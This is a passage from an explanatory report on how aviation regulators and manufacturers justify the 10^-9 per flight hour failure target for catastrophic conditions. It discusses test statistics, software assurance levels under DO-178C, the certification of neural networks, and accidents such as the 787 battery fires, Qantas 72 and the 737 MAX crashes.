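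Knight and Leveson had already found experimentally that separately written programs tend to share failures. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, far more versions failed together than would be expected if their failures were independent, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini argued that this can happen even if the teams never influence each other, because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. An input that makes one team's program fail is therefore more likely to make another's fail. Littlewood and Strigini still thought that using several versions made a system more reliable, though by much less than independence would imply.

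Flight software might behave differently from these programs, which failed often enough for the experimenters to study. But Butler and Finelli point out that no feasible experiment could show whether it does, because versions reliable enough for flight would fail together too rarely to provide any data.

### Evidence from outside the test

The Bayesian result leaves room for strong prior evidence, and a manufacturer has several possible sources of it. One is the record of its development methods. If a method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds again is:

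(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Ten earlier successes give a 92 per cent probability that the next project will succeed, and it takes 98 to reach 99 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini think these figures are probably optimistic, because the calculation treats the new project as similar to the old ones and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. An earlier product also counts as a success only if it achieved the extremely low failure rate, which the manufacturer would somehow have to know.

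Engineers can also sometimes prove mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, which is a more complete check than any amount of testing. But the proof may contain an error, and the specification may misdescribe the aircraft or its surroundings. A proof is also evidence that a program has no faults, which Rushby and colleagues treat as a separate probability, and it provides little information about how often a faulty program would fail.

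Manufacturers can also change a proven design in small steps, so that most of its record still applies. This works best when engineers can predict how each change will affect the rest of the system. It is less dependable for large software programs. Littlewood and Strigini report that some eventually reach a point where a repair is as likely to make them worse as better.

Combining these sources gives more confidence than any one of them alone, but the two researchers did not expect it to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They later rejected the common reading that their paper set a fixed limit of about 10^-4 or 10^-5 on what anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and it changes with technology.

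### Whether the tests resemble operation

All these calculations assume that the system meets the same conditions in testing as in service, and equally often. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same computer operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, because people use it differently at each site. For an aircraft, the relevant conditions include weather, maintenance, the habits of ordinary crews and faults in neighbouring systems.

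The age of the units also matters. A thousand new units running for a year provide 8.8 million hours, but no evidence of how units perform in their tenth year. The formula gives equal weight to hours on new and old units, which is reasonable only while the failure rate stays constant. Adding more units shortens the test, so the result depends more on this assumption.

### What regulators use tests for

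Regulators did not ask for a statistical demonstration of 10^-9. In its 1982 circular, the FAA called for analysis, supported where necessary by tests on the ground, in flight or in a simulator. The JAA went further in 1990, stating that manufacturers did not have to run tests to verify failure conditions they had classified as catastrophic, or flight tests to verify the effects of hazardous ones. In 2024 the FAA still asked for safety analyses first, with tests where necessary to confirm the effects of failures. It accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because nobody can determine every state they could enter.

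Confirming the effect of a failure is much easier than measuring its rate, because engineers can cause the failure instead of waiting for it. They can switch off two generators on the ground and see whether the remaining supply keeps the essential equipment running. A few trials may be enough if the equipment responds the same way each time. The test supports one branch of the fault tree, but the probability that both generators fail still comes from calculation.

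Engineers also test to expose faults, so they choose difficult conditions. The more difficult the conditions, the less the test hours resemble ordinary flying, and the less useful they are for estimating a failure rate. The design may also change during testing. Under the American flight-test rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), an applicant must stop flying if it finds a problem that could make further testing unduly dangerous or the data meaningless, and may resume only after showing that it has taken corrective action.

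The 150 or 300 hours of reliability flying are part of what the FAA calls "function and reliability" testing. Under the rule, these tests must provide "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable and work properly. In a training quiz on the rule, ARSA (2025), an American trade association for aircraft repair companies, marks as false the statement that the tests must establish "technical certainty".

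A failure during such a test can still be decisive evidence against the calculated figure. If a condition with a calculated probability of 10^-9 per hour occurs in the first 1,000 hours, either a one-in-a-million event has happened or, far more plausibly, the calculation is wrong.

Engineers still disagree about what regulators should do when a requirement is too strict to test. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that some people had used arguments like theirs to defend certification without a numerical demonstration, while others wanted to abandon probabilities for design faults. They rejected both positions and wanted regulators to know how much confidence the evidence justifies that a flight-control system meets 10^-9, even if that confidence is low, before deciding whether to let the aircraft fly. They also suggested that regulators could set a less strict requirement for the first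 part of a system's life and openly defend the extra risk as a social and political choice.

Engineers can also design the rest of the system so that no single piece of software has to be so reliable. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini cited draft British nuclear guidance under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety systems.

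## Software and learned components, which have no assigned failure rate

Unlike the draft British nuclear guidance, aviation regulators do not assign software a failure rate. A fault tree for a catastrophic failure condition includes failure rates for worn bearings and burnt-out relays, but not for mistakes in the flight-control program.

### How a design error differs from wear

Two relays in separate channels wear a little differently, so they will probably fail on different days. A programming mistake is in every copy of the program from the first flight and takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it occur, so two channels running the same program on the same inputs will go wrong at the same time.

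The Boeing 787 had an error of this kind in the units that control its generators. According to an airworthiness directive the FAA issued in 2015, a software counter in each unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then went into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had been switched on at the same time, they would all enter this mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, in any phase of flight. Had engineers given each unit a failure probability of 10^-4 per hour and multiplied the four probabilities, they would have got 10^-16 for all four failing. The true probability of failure from this cause was zero for 247 days and close to one on the next. Until Boeing had new software ready, the FAA made airlines cut the power at least every 120 days.

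Most software errors depend on rarer and less regular conditions than a counter filling up, so in principle they have a failure rate. But a developer who knew of a dangerous error would correct it, so the dangerous errors that remain are the ones nobody has found. In its 1982 circular, the FAA wrote that neither it nor the industry had found a valid quantitative method for evaluating the probability of system errors. In the 1988 version, it wrote that it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors that remain once design and testing are complete.

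The fault tree therefore treats software as perfect. When a manufacturer calculates a rate of 5 × 10^-10 per flight hour for the loss of a computerised system, the figure holds only if the program contains no error that could cause the loss.

### Assurance levels in place of probabilities

Regulators rely on development assurance to make that condition plausible. A manufacturer following ARP4754, SAE's guide to developing aircraft systems, gives each function a development assurance level based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to, and then assigns levels to the software and hardware that carry out the function. For software, the level determines how many objectives the developer must meet under DO-178C, the 2011 edition of a standard from the American body RTCA. Rushby and colleagues count 71 objectives for Level A. The standard also requires someone other than the developer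 to verify some of them:

| Worst failure condition | Level | Objectives | Objectives needing independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | E | None | None |

Many of the objectives concern traceability. Developers must show that every software requirement follows from a system requirement or has a stated justification, that every piece of code implements a requirement, and that tests cover all the requirements. They must also measure how much of the program's structure the tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program deploys the spoilers only when there is weight on both main wheels, one test with weight on both would execute the statement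 that deploys them. Level A also requires a test with weight on only the left wheel and another with weight on only the right.

Classifying a failure condition as catastrophic leads to both the Level A requirement for software and the 10^-9 probability target, but DO-178C does not otherwise connect the two. Engineers sometimes call Level A software "10^-9 software", which is therefore a mistake. Level B has only two fewer objectives than Level A, although the failure conditions it applies to are allowed to be a hundred times more probable.

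Meeting the objectives also does not show that the requirements were right. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, a short paper on the previous edition, Daniels (2014) describes the standard's goal as correctly implementing the requirements that system designers allocate to software. He cites a compendium of computer-related incidents in which the software had usually done what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe in unforeseen circumstances. One example is a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw. The system-level process under ARP4754 is meant to find such mistakes, but it does not produce a probability either.

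ARP4754 lets manufacturers use redundancy in place of some development assurance. If a catastrophic failure condition requires errors in two independent items, the 2010 edition allows Level A for one and a level as low as C for the other, or Level B for both. This is reasonable only if two teams seldom make mistakes that take effect at the same time.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested a strong form of that idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The experimenters accepted a version only if it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran the 27 accepted versions on a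 million inputs and checked the results against a reference program.

Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on roughly 126 inputs. Two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight versions failed at once on two of those inputs.

Redundancy still helped. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three versions, averaged over all 2,925 possible trios, would have been wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, a nineteenth of the figure for the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong on about one input in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

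The result provoked a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had developed the technique of voting among separately written programs. They considered the experiment a poor test of the technique because the problem was small and the process too casual. They argued that teams working under stricter rules on specification, isolation and testing would make few related mistakes. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they had tested one assumption and had never concluded that voting was useless. They also pointed to failures shared by versions in the Los Angeles group's own experiments.

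The critics' objection to student programs has merit, but it supports only the claim that a better process produces fewer shared failures. A manufacturer that multiplies failure probabilities needs to know how many shared failures remain, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that no feasible experiment could measure this for flight software. DO-178 similarly treats dissimilar versions as additional protection whose extent engineers usually cannot measure. The experiment does not rule out ARP4754's trade between levels, but that trade is a judgement about engineering practice, made without a calculated probability.

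### The case for fault-freeness

It is still odd to infer how often an aircraft will fail from reviews and traceability tables. The most convincing account of the link comes from Rushby and colleagues, who build on work by Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo. They propose that additional assurance raises confidence in a single fixed property, fault-freeness, which means that the software contains no fault that could cause a failure of the severity in question. One could instead say that assurance indicates fewer faults and hence a lower failure rate, but then someone would have to convert faults into rates.

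Let p be the probability that the software is fault-free, and q the probability that it fails on any one flight if it is faulty. Then:

probability of n flights without failure = p + (1 - p) × (1 - q)^n

Let p be the probability that the software is fault-free. Fault-free software never fails, so this possibility adds p to the chance of completing n flights without a software failure, however large n is. The rest of that chance comes from the possibility that the software is faulty but hasn't yet failed, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. If p is 0.9, the chance that the whole fleet completes its life without a software failure is at least 0.9, whether that life lasts a million flights or a billion.

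If a program has a 90 per cent chance of being free of faults, it has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing, however many hours it flies. A failure condition with a rate of exactly 10^-9 per hour has almost the same chance of not occurring over 100 million flight hours, because e^(-0.1) is 0.905, but over a billion hours that chance falls to 37 per cent. Moderate confidence that a program is fault-free can therefore support a claim about a fleet's entire life. An assessor can reasonably reach 90 per cent confidence by reading the program's requirements, code and proofs, whereas direct evidence for a rate of 10^-9 would take billions of hours of testing.

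The argument fits the rule's wording, that a catastrophic failure condition should not occur in the life of the fleet, better than it fits the average probability per flight hour. Confidence that software is fault-free does not limit how often it would fail if it did have faults. Suppose the probability p that the software is fault-free is 0.9, and faulty software would fail once in 1,000 flights. The probability of failure on the first flight is then 0.1 × 10^-3, or 10^-4, which is far too high to count as extremely improbable.

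The number also applies to one program at a time. If an airliner had ten Level A programs, each with an independent 0.9 probability of being fault-free, the chance that all ten were fault-free would be 35 per cent. For that chance to be about 90 per cent, each program would need a 0.99 probability of being fault-free.

### Confidence from early service

Flights without a failure make both problems smaller, because software that fails often is likely to show it soon. Rushby and colleagues want a prediction that does not depend on guessing q, so they use the least favourable value it could have. The table applies their approach to software that has completed some number of flights without failing, and gives the lowest possible chance that it completes the next batch too:

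| Size of the next batch | Initial belief in fault-freeness: 0.9 | Initial belief: 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many flights | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| The same number | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Ten times as many | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| No limit | 90% | 99% |

Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who knew almost nothing about the system in advance, could expect only a 50 per cent chance that a system with no failures so far would run for as long again without one. If the observer starts out 90 per cent confident that the system has no faults, that chance rises to at least 97.4 per cent.

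A thousand test flights are therefore weak evidence about the hundred million flights that a successful type may make, but decent evidence about the next thousand. Rushby and colleagues argue that this is enough at first, because when a type enters service the regulator only needs confidence in a small fleet for perhaps six months. If that period passes without a failure, it supports a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six months, and so on as the fleet grows. They call this bootstrapping, and contend that it is the first scientific explanation of why software certification in commercial aviation works.

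It depends on three conditions that airlines and manufacturers may not meet. Growth has to be gradual, because a fleet that expands a hundredfold in one step falls back almost to the floor. The software must stay the same, or the manufacturer must have good reason to believe that an update introduced no new fault. And the early record has to include the conditions that later flights will encounter. The 787's generator software could have run without failing for any number of flights if someone had cut the power every few weeks.

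### From assurance level to probability

All of this requires a value for p, which Rushby and colleagues did not give for any level of DO-178C. They proposed two ways to find it. One is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a flaw those objectives are meant to exclude. The other is to count the systems in service that have never had such a failure. Rushby and colleagues acknowledge that certifiers may be wrong about their own success, and that a system that has not failed yet may still contain a fault.

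In 2014 Daniels found no public data on the defect rate of Level A software, on how the levels differ, or on what any individual objective contributes. The one comparison he could cite came from Andy German's analysis of software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. German used tools that examine code without running it and found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B. This leaves the extra confidence placed in Level A without any measured basis, but it does not show that the extra work is wasted, because an anomaly need not be dangerous and the two levels have nearly the same objectives.

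Daniels suggested an experiment with existing open-source software. One team would verify it to Level D. Another would verify it to Level C and then do the extra work for B and A, recording the defects found at each stage. This would show what defects each level of verification finds for the effort it takes, but not how many remain after Level A.

His best evidence was the service record. More than 22,000 certified jets were flying, and nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to a software failure. He wrote this before the 737 MAX crashes, and called the result "comforting and surprising" because he could not say which part of the standard was responsible. Rushby, whom he quotes, suspected that the industry's experience and conservatism were part of the reason, and worried that outsourcing could erode both. If so, p depends as much on the developer as on the standard,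 and another industry that adopted the 71 objectives might not get the same value.

### Why neural networks do not fit the scheme

A neural network computes its output from thousands or millions of numerical weights, which a training process adjusts until the network performs well on example data. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that this breaks the traceability from requirements to code that DO-178C depends on. Designers can state what the network must do, but they cannot derive the weights from that requirement or trace a given weight back to it. The FAA adds that failure modes and effects analysis is difficult because engineers may be unable to identify the network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

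Structural coverage is also much less informative for a neural network. The code that runs the network is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions, so a handful of tests can execute every line and reveal very little about how the network responds to an unfamiliar image.

The fault-freeness argument does not work for the usual kind of network either. Developers of an image classifier expect it to make some errors and try to keep them below a threshold. If everyone knows that a component sometimes gives a dangerously wrong answer, p is zero, so the floor disappears and only the shrinking term is left. The committee writing an industry standard for machine learning in aviation seems to hold two conflicting views. Its presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but also equates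 safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

Tests can measure a network's error rate, but using that rate in a fault tree can understate the risk because the errors may not be independent. Suppose a landing system takes ten camera images a second and misplaces the runway in one image in 10,000. It will make 3.6 errors an hour. If it takes three wrong images in a row to mislead the system, and the errors are independent, this will happen at a rate of 3.6 × 10^-8 per hour, still 36 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. But low sun or a wet runway can spoil hundreds of consecutive images, so the real rate could be far higher. Adding a second copy of the network would not help, because it would fail on the same images.

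Developers can try to prove safety properties of some small neural networks. *Bounding the Black Box*, the proposal for statistical certification, describes how Katz and colleagues proved exact safety properties of a network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Such a proof is close to a claim of fault-freeness for those properties. The proposal puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons and attributes it to the general problem being NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and does not itself set a size limit. Camera systems face a more basic obstacle, because someone would have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels are a runway.

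### What regulators would accept in late 2026

European regulators have gone furthest in proposing replacements for the missing steps. EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) introduces "learning assurance". Developers must define the conditions in which the component will operate and show that their data represent those conditions completely and correctly. They must then show that the trained model performs adequately on data it has not seen and stays robust in all foreseeable conditions. EASA accepts that these steps may not fully open the "black box", and asks for separate measures against the remaining risk.

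In the same document, EASA limits the levels at which it will accept learned components for now. Components trained by supervised learning, in which people label the examples with the right answers, may contain nothing at Level A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the highest acceptable level is D. EASA gives lack of experience as one reason, and admits that it does not yet have methods of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at the top levels.

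The joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, set the same limit for aircraft. Its draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324, goes no higher than Level C and covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. Air traffic systems on the ground have their own scale of software levels, and for these the draft includes the second-highest level, which EASA's concept paper excludes.

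The FAA has set no such ceiling. In its roadmap, it expects the existing regulations for aircraft systems to be adequate for networks that stay fixed after training, but considers the guidance on software and hardware inadequate. It treats networks that keep learning in service as a research topic and says they may need new rules. It suggests starting with functions whose failure would be minor and moving to those with more serious failures as experience accumulates. In the meantime, it handles proposals project by project.

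| Document | Status in late 2026 | Highest level for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Issue 02 published; proposed Issue 03 went out for comment | Issue 02: C if supervised, D if unsupervised |
| EASA rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025, with a second proposal to follow | Limited at first |
| FAA roadmap | First version, 2024 | No fixed limit; start with minor conditions |
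| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | C |

None of these is a binding rule for learned components. NPA 2025-07, a proposal EASA issued to meet the high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act, could lead to one. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA said in Halldale's trade article *Navigating the Runway* that the first proposal restricts how critical an AI system may be "initially" and forbids learning during operation. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected to any wording that could give AI systems even limited operational authority.

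The industry standard is late. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. EASA's guidance is moving faster. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) dates the proposed Issue 03 to 3 June. EASA's announcement says the issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. Covering a technique in guidance does not mean allowing it in critical functions.

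So neither Issue 02 nor the draft standard allows a neural network whose own error could cause a catastrophe, and the FAA has not described how anyone would get one approved. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, reports that developers have shown machine learning can satisfy conventional assurance up to Level C in selected applications, such as recognising runway signs. Level C corresponds to major failure conditions, two classes below catastrophic. The paper finds standard verification methods insufficient above that level.

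A network might still contribute to a function with catastrophic failure conditions if conventional Level A software checked its output and could take over. The trade in ARP4754 seems to permit this for ordinary software. EASA makes it harder for networks by forbidding any reduction in assurance level for items within a machine-learning component. The arrangement also works only where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A conventional program can compare a network's estimate of the runway's position with satellite navigation, but if it can detect every dangerous estimate, the safety of the landing depends on that program.

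The first certified uses will probably be more modest. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expects AI to be certified first in systems that alert crews to a possible runway overrun, then in systems that detect other aircraft.

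## What accidents and fleet experience show about the figure

Once an aircraft type enters service, its fleet accumulates flight hours far faster than any test programme could. If a particular failure condition has never occurred in service, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is 3 divided by the hours flown, the same as for a test with no failures. No fleet has flown enough hours to bring that bound down to 10^-9 per hour, but service experience can prove a prediction wrong in as few as 52,000 hours.

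### What the largest fleets can support

In a November 2025 fact sheet, Airbus (2025) reported that the A320neo family, the re-engined version of its best-selling airliner, had flown more than 38 million hours. A later edition of the same fact sheet gives more than 44 million hours and 12,497 deliveries for the A320 family as a whole, including 4,387 neos.

If each of the 8,110 older aircraft had flown 50,000 hours, which is probably generous, the whole family would have flown about 450 million hours. Boeing has delivered a similar number of 737s over a longer period. At 50,000 hours each, 12,000 of them would have flown 600 million hours.

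| Fleet | Flight hours | Upper bound on a condition that never occurred | Multiple of the 10^-9 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320neo family | 44 million | 6.8 × 10^-8 | 68 |
| Whole A320 family (estimate) | 450 million | 6.7 × 10^-9 | 7 |
| Whole 737 family (estimate) | 600 million | 5 × 10^-9 | 5 |
| All large Western-built jets since 1959 | 1,969 million | 1.5 × 10^-9 | 1.5 |

The last row comes within the factor of three that the FAA tolerates, but it means little in practice because a Comet and a 787 share hardly any failure conditions. Even combined, these jets would need another 13 years of flying at the 2025 rate to reach three billion hours.

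Fleet hours are better evidence of the total risk from systems, which the British regulators wanted to keep below 10^-7 per flight hour. An aircraft type needs 30 million hours without a catastrophe caused by its systems to support that total at 95 per cent confidence. With 44 million such hours, the upper bound on the total falls to 6.8 × 10^-8. If the type has one hundred catastrophic failure conditions, their average probability is then below 10^-9 per flight hour. Service experience can therefore confirm the regulators' original aim, but not that each condition meets the 10^-9 limit, because a single condition could account for nearly all of the total.

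These bounds assume that every hour counted is evidence about the aircraft flying today. Manufacturers change engines, computers and software during a type's production, and an hour flown with the old software is weak evidence about the new. Pooling variants gives more hours and a tighter bound, but the bound applies to a new variant only if the change did not affect the failure condition in question.

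This evidence also comes only after regulators have approved the aircraft. A bound of 3 divided by the hours flown is the rate at which three occurrences would have been expected in those hours. The A320neo's hours can therefore rule out only rates at which a single failure condition would already have been expected to cause about three or more catastrophes.

### The Boeing 787 batteries

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of an empty Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. A mechanic found a lithium-ion battery smoking, with two flames at its connector. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery of the same model failed.

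Boeing had predicted that a 787 battery cell would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), a report by the American accident investigator, the NTSB, the 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. That is one event in about 26,000 hours, or 385 times the predicted rate. At the predicted rate, the chance of two or more events in 52,000 hours was about 1 in 74,000. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in under 250,000 hours, about 120 times the predicted rate.

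The prediction came from the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa. It had about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design in service, and none had failed. To support Boeing's figure at 95 per cent confidence for an aircraft with two eight-cell batteries, each of those cells would have had to run without failure for about 34,000 hours, or four years. The calculation may have been a fair estimate for industrial batteries. The NTSB regarded the statistical method as normal for components under similar stresses, but it could find no documented comparison between the industrial cells' working conditions and those on an aircraft.

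Boeing's analysis also left out internal short circuits as a cause of battery fires. Boeing had classified venting with fire as catastrophic and venting without fire as hazardous. It identified overcharging as the only known cause of fire, and set requirements to keep the probability of overcharging below 10^-9 per flight hour. It expected an internal short circuit to make only one cell vent, without fire. At Boston, a short circuit in one cell led all eight to overheat.

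The assumption that the other cells would survive rested largely on one test in 2006, in which engineers drove a steel nail through a cell. They used a preproduction battery without the electrical grounding used on the aircraft, and did not heat it to its maximum operating temperature. When the NTSB repeated the test at that temperature, the failure spread to every cell. Japanese investigators ran three tests, and the failure spread in the two where the battery was grounded.

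The predicted rate, the list of causes and the assumption that cells fail independently were therefore all wrong. The classification was sound even though nobody died, because a fire of that kind could have started in flight. The Japan Transport Safety Board also found that cell venting was very likely connected with the unexpected opening of a contactor, a heavy-duty switch. It wanted investigators to consider whether the risk of losing all electrical power should be reassessed.

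The FAA grounded the American fleet until airlines installed a modified battery. Among other changes, Boeing put the battery in a steel enclosure and added a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. These measures limit the harm from a battery failure, so safety depends less on an estimate of how rarely one occurs.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when its flight-control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw most of those not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously.

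The computers were responding to false measurements of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Three separate units supplied this measurement, and one had begun to send spikes, which are brief, wildly wrong values. The computers were designed to handle one faulty unit. When one of the two main readings disagreed with the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. They then returned to current values, and if a second spike arrived at just that moment, they could use it as a valid measurement.

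The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that Airbus had classified a pitch-down caused by a false angle of attack as hazardous, which allows a probability of 10^-7 per flight hour, but chose to meet the stricter limit of 10^-9. Airbus identified one combination of failures that could cause the pitch-down, two units sending wrong data at the same time, and calculated that its probability was below 10^-9. The analysis did not include repeated spikes from a single unit.

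The pitch-down happened once in 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, a rate of about 3.6 × 10^-8 per hour. The ATSB noted that this was within the limit for a hazardous condition, and considered a worse outcome very unlikely. The rate fits less well with Airbus's stricter aim of 10^-9, because at that rate the chance of seeing even one such event by then would have been less than 3 per cent. The calculation for two bad units may still have been correct, because the accident happened another way.

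The faulty units also met their reliability targets. Investigators knew of only three cases of the spikes in 128 million hours of unit operation, or one per 43 million hours. The specification allowed each unit to send undetected wrong data about a thousand times as often as that. A more reliable unit would have made such an accident less likely, but Airbus had no numerical reason to ask for one.

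Those three cases came from only two units, both in Qantas aircraft, and one unit caused two of them. Qantas's A330s flew about 313,000 hours between 2003 and 2008. With three units per aircraft, the airline's rate per unit-hour was more than a hundred times the worldwide average. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it singles out the airline that had all three cases. Still, the ATSB thought that only a small number of units were probably susceptible. If so, the worldwide average understated the rate for those units and overstated it for the rest.

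Airbus introduced the missing cause while fixing a different problem, which a test flight had revealed in December 1991. Before that change, it processed these measurements the same way as on the A320, with no 1.2-second storage period. Simulations, tests and a new safety assessment did not expose the weakness, and regulators told the ATSB that they would not normally have examined such a change closely. The A320 kept its method and would not have reacted the same way.

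### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor gave a reading for the angle of attack that was far too high. MCAS, a function Boeing had added to improve the aircraft's handling, responded by repeatedly moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. A high reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate it.

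Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classified this failure condition as major in normal flight. Major is two classes below catastrophic, so the permitted probability was 10^-5 per flight hour instead of 10^-9.

The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that the pilots would quickly recognise the movement of the tail, pull back on the controls, and use the trim switches to remove the extra force. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer and switch off the electric trim. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that Boeing assumed a crew could deal with the malfunction correctly within three seconds.

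Boeing checked the classification with pilots in a simulator, but simulated only the movement of the tail. A real sensor failure also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that pilots on the two accident flights, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. The crew of the previous flight regained control with the remedy Boeing expected, switching off the electric trim, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. It was not safe to rely on every crew finding that remedy in time.

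The classification also determined how closely engineers examined the design. The Indonesian investigators found that a major condition did not require the detailed failure modes and fault tree analyses that a hazardous or catastrophic one would have needed (quoted in AirInsight). Boeing later increased the distance MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, reassessed the hazard and kept the same classification. The investigators concluded that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design and redundancy (quoted in Anchorage Daily News, 2019).

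Unintended activations may well have stayed within the permitted rate for a major condition. If the MAX fleet averaged 200 aircraft over its first 22 months, each flying 3,500 hours a year, it flew about 1.3 million hours. The three known flights with unintended activations then give a rate of 2.3 × 10^-6 per hour, well below the limit of 10^-5. The two crashes give 1.5 × 10^-6, about 1,500 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The main error was therefore the classification, which followed from the assumption about pilots. A correct classification would have triggered the fail-safe rule, which prohibits any design in which one faulty sensor can cause a crash, however reliable the sensors are.

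These crashes also show how pooling variants can mislead. Dividing two crashes by an estimated 600 million hours for all 737s gives 3.3 × 10^-9 per hour, close to what the FAA might accept. But those hours include flights by earlier 737s, which did not have MCAS. Earlier 737s did have false stall warnings. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, cites Boeing records of 27 stick-shaker events during or soon after take-off on 737s between 2001 and 2018. In most of these cases, the crew turned back and landed. On the MAX, the same kind of sensor fault could also cause MCAS to move the tail.

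Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification. The FAA wrote its 2024 circular partly to carry out that law's instruction that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and how long pilots would take to respond to them.

### The A320 computer recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. Several people were hurt, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. The affected computer controls the elevators and ailerons, which pitch and roll the aircraft. About 6,000 aircraft of the A320 family, more than half of those in service, needed a modification before they could carry passengers again. Mechanics reloaded an earlier version of the software on most of them, and the rest needed different hardware.

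Engineers had known for decades that a high-energy particle can pass through a memory chip and change a stored value without damaging the chip. After the Qantas accident, the manufacturer of the A330's measuring units estimated that this would happen in one unit's memory about once in 51,000 hours. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft with one such unit each, flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about 59 such errors a year. Designers therefore have to expect corrupted data and make the computer detect or tolerate it. The ATSB could not determine whether a particle had triggered the Qantas data spikes, but it identified such events as a continuing risk for airborne equipment.

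Airbus's announcement gave no predicted rate for the pitch-down, so we cannot tell from the event whether a calculation was wrong. The earlier software was safe enough to go back to, which suggests a gap in the analysis of the newer version. There is no sign that Airbus misjudged the severity or that several computers failed together. Old evidence can also lose its value quickly when software changes. The A320 family had flown hundreds of millions of hours, but few of them with the software Airbus had to withdraw.

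### Competing explanations of the safety record

Each of the four cases involved a cause, an interaction or a human response that analysts had missed or misjudged. None began with a one-in-a-billion coincidence of two well-understood parts failing together. That makes it harder to credit the numerical limit with the industry's low accident rate.

Accident reports are a biased sample, however, because they describe the hazards that engineers failed to control. If a fault tree gives a probability of 10^-7 and the manufacturer adds another channel in response, any accident this prevents never appears in a report. The cases show that the calculations can miss serious hazards, but we can't use them to estimate how many crashes the calculations have prevented.

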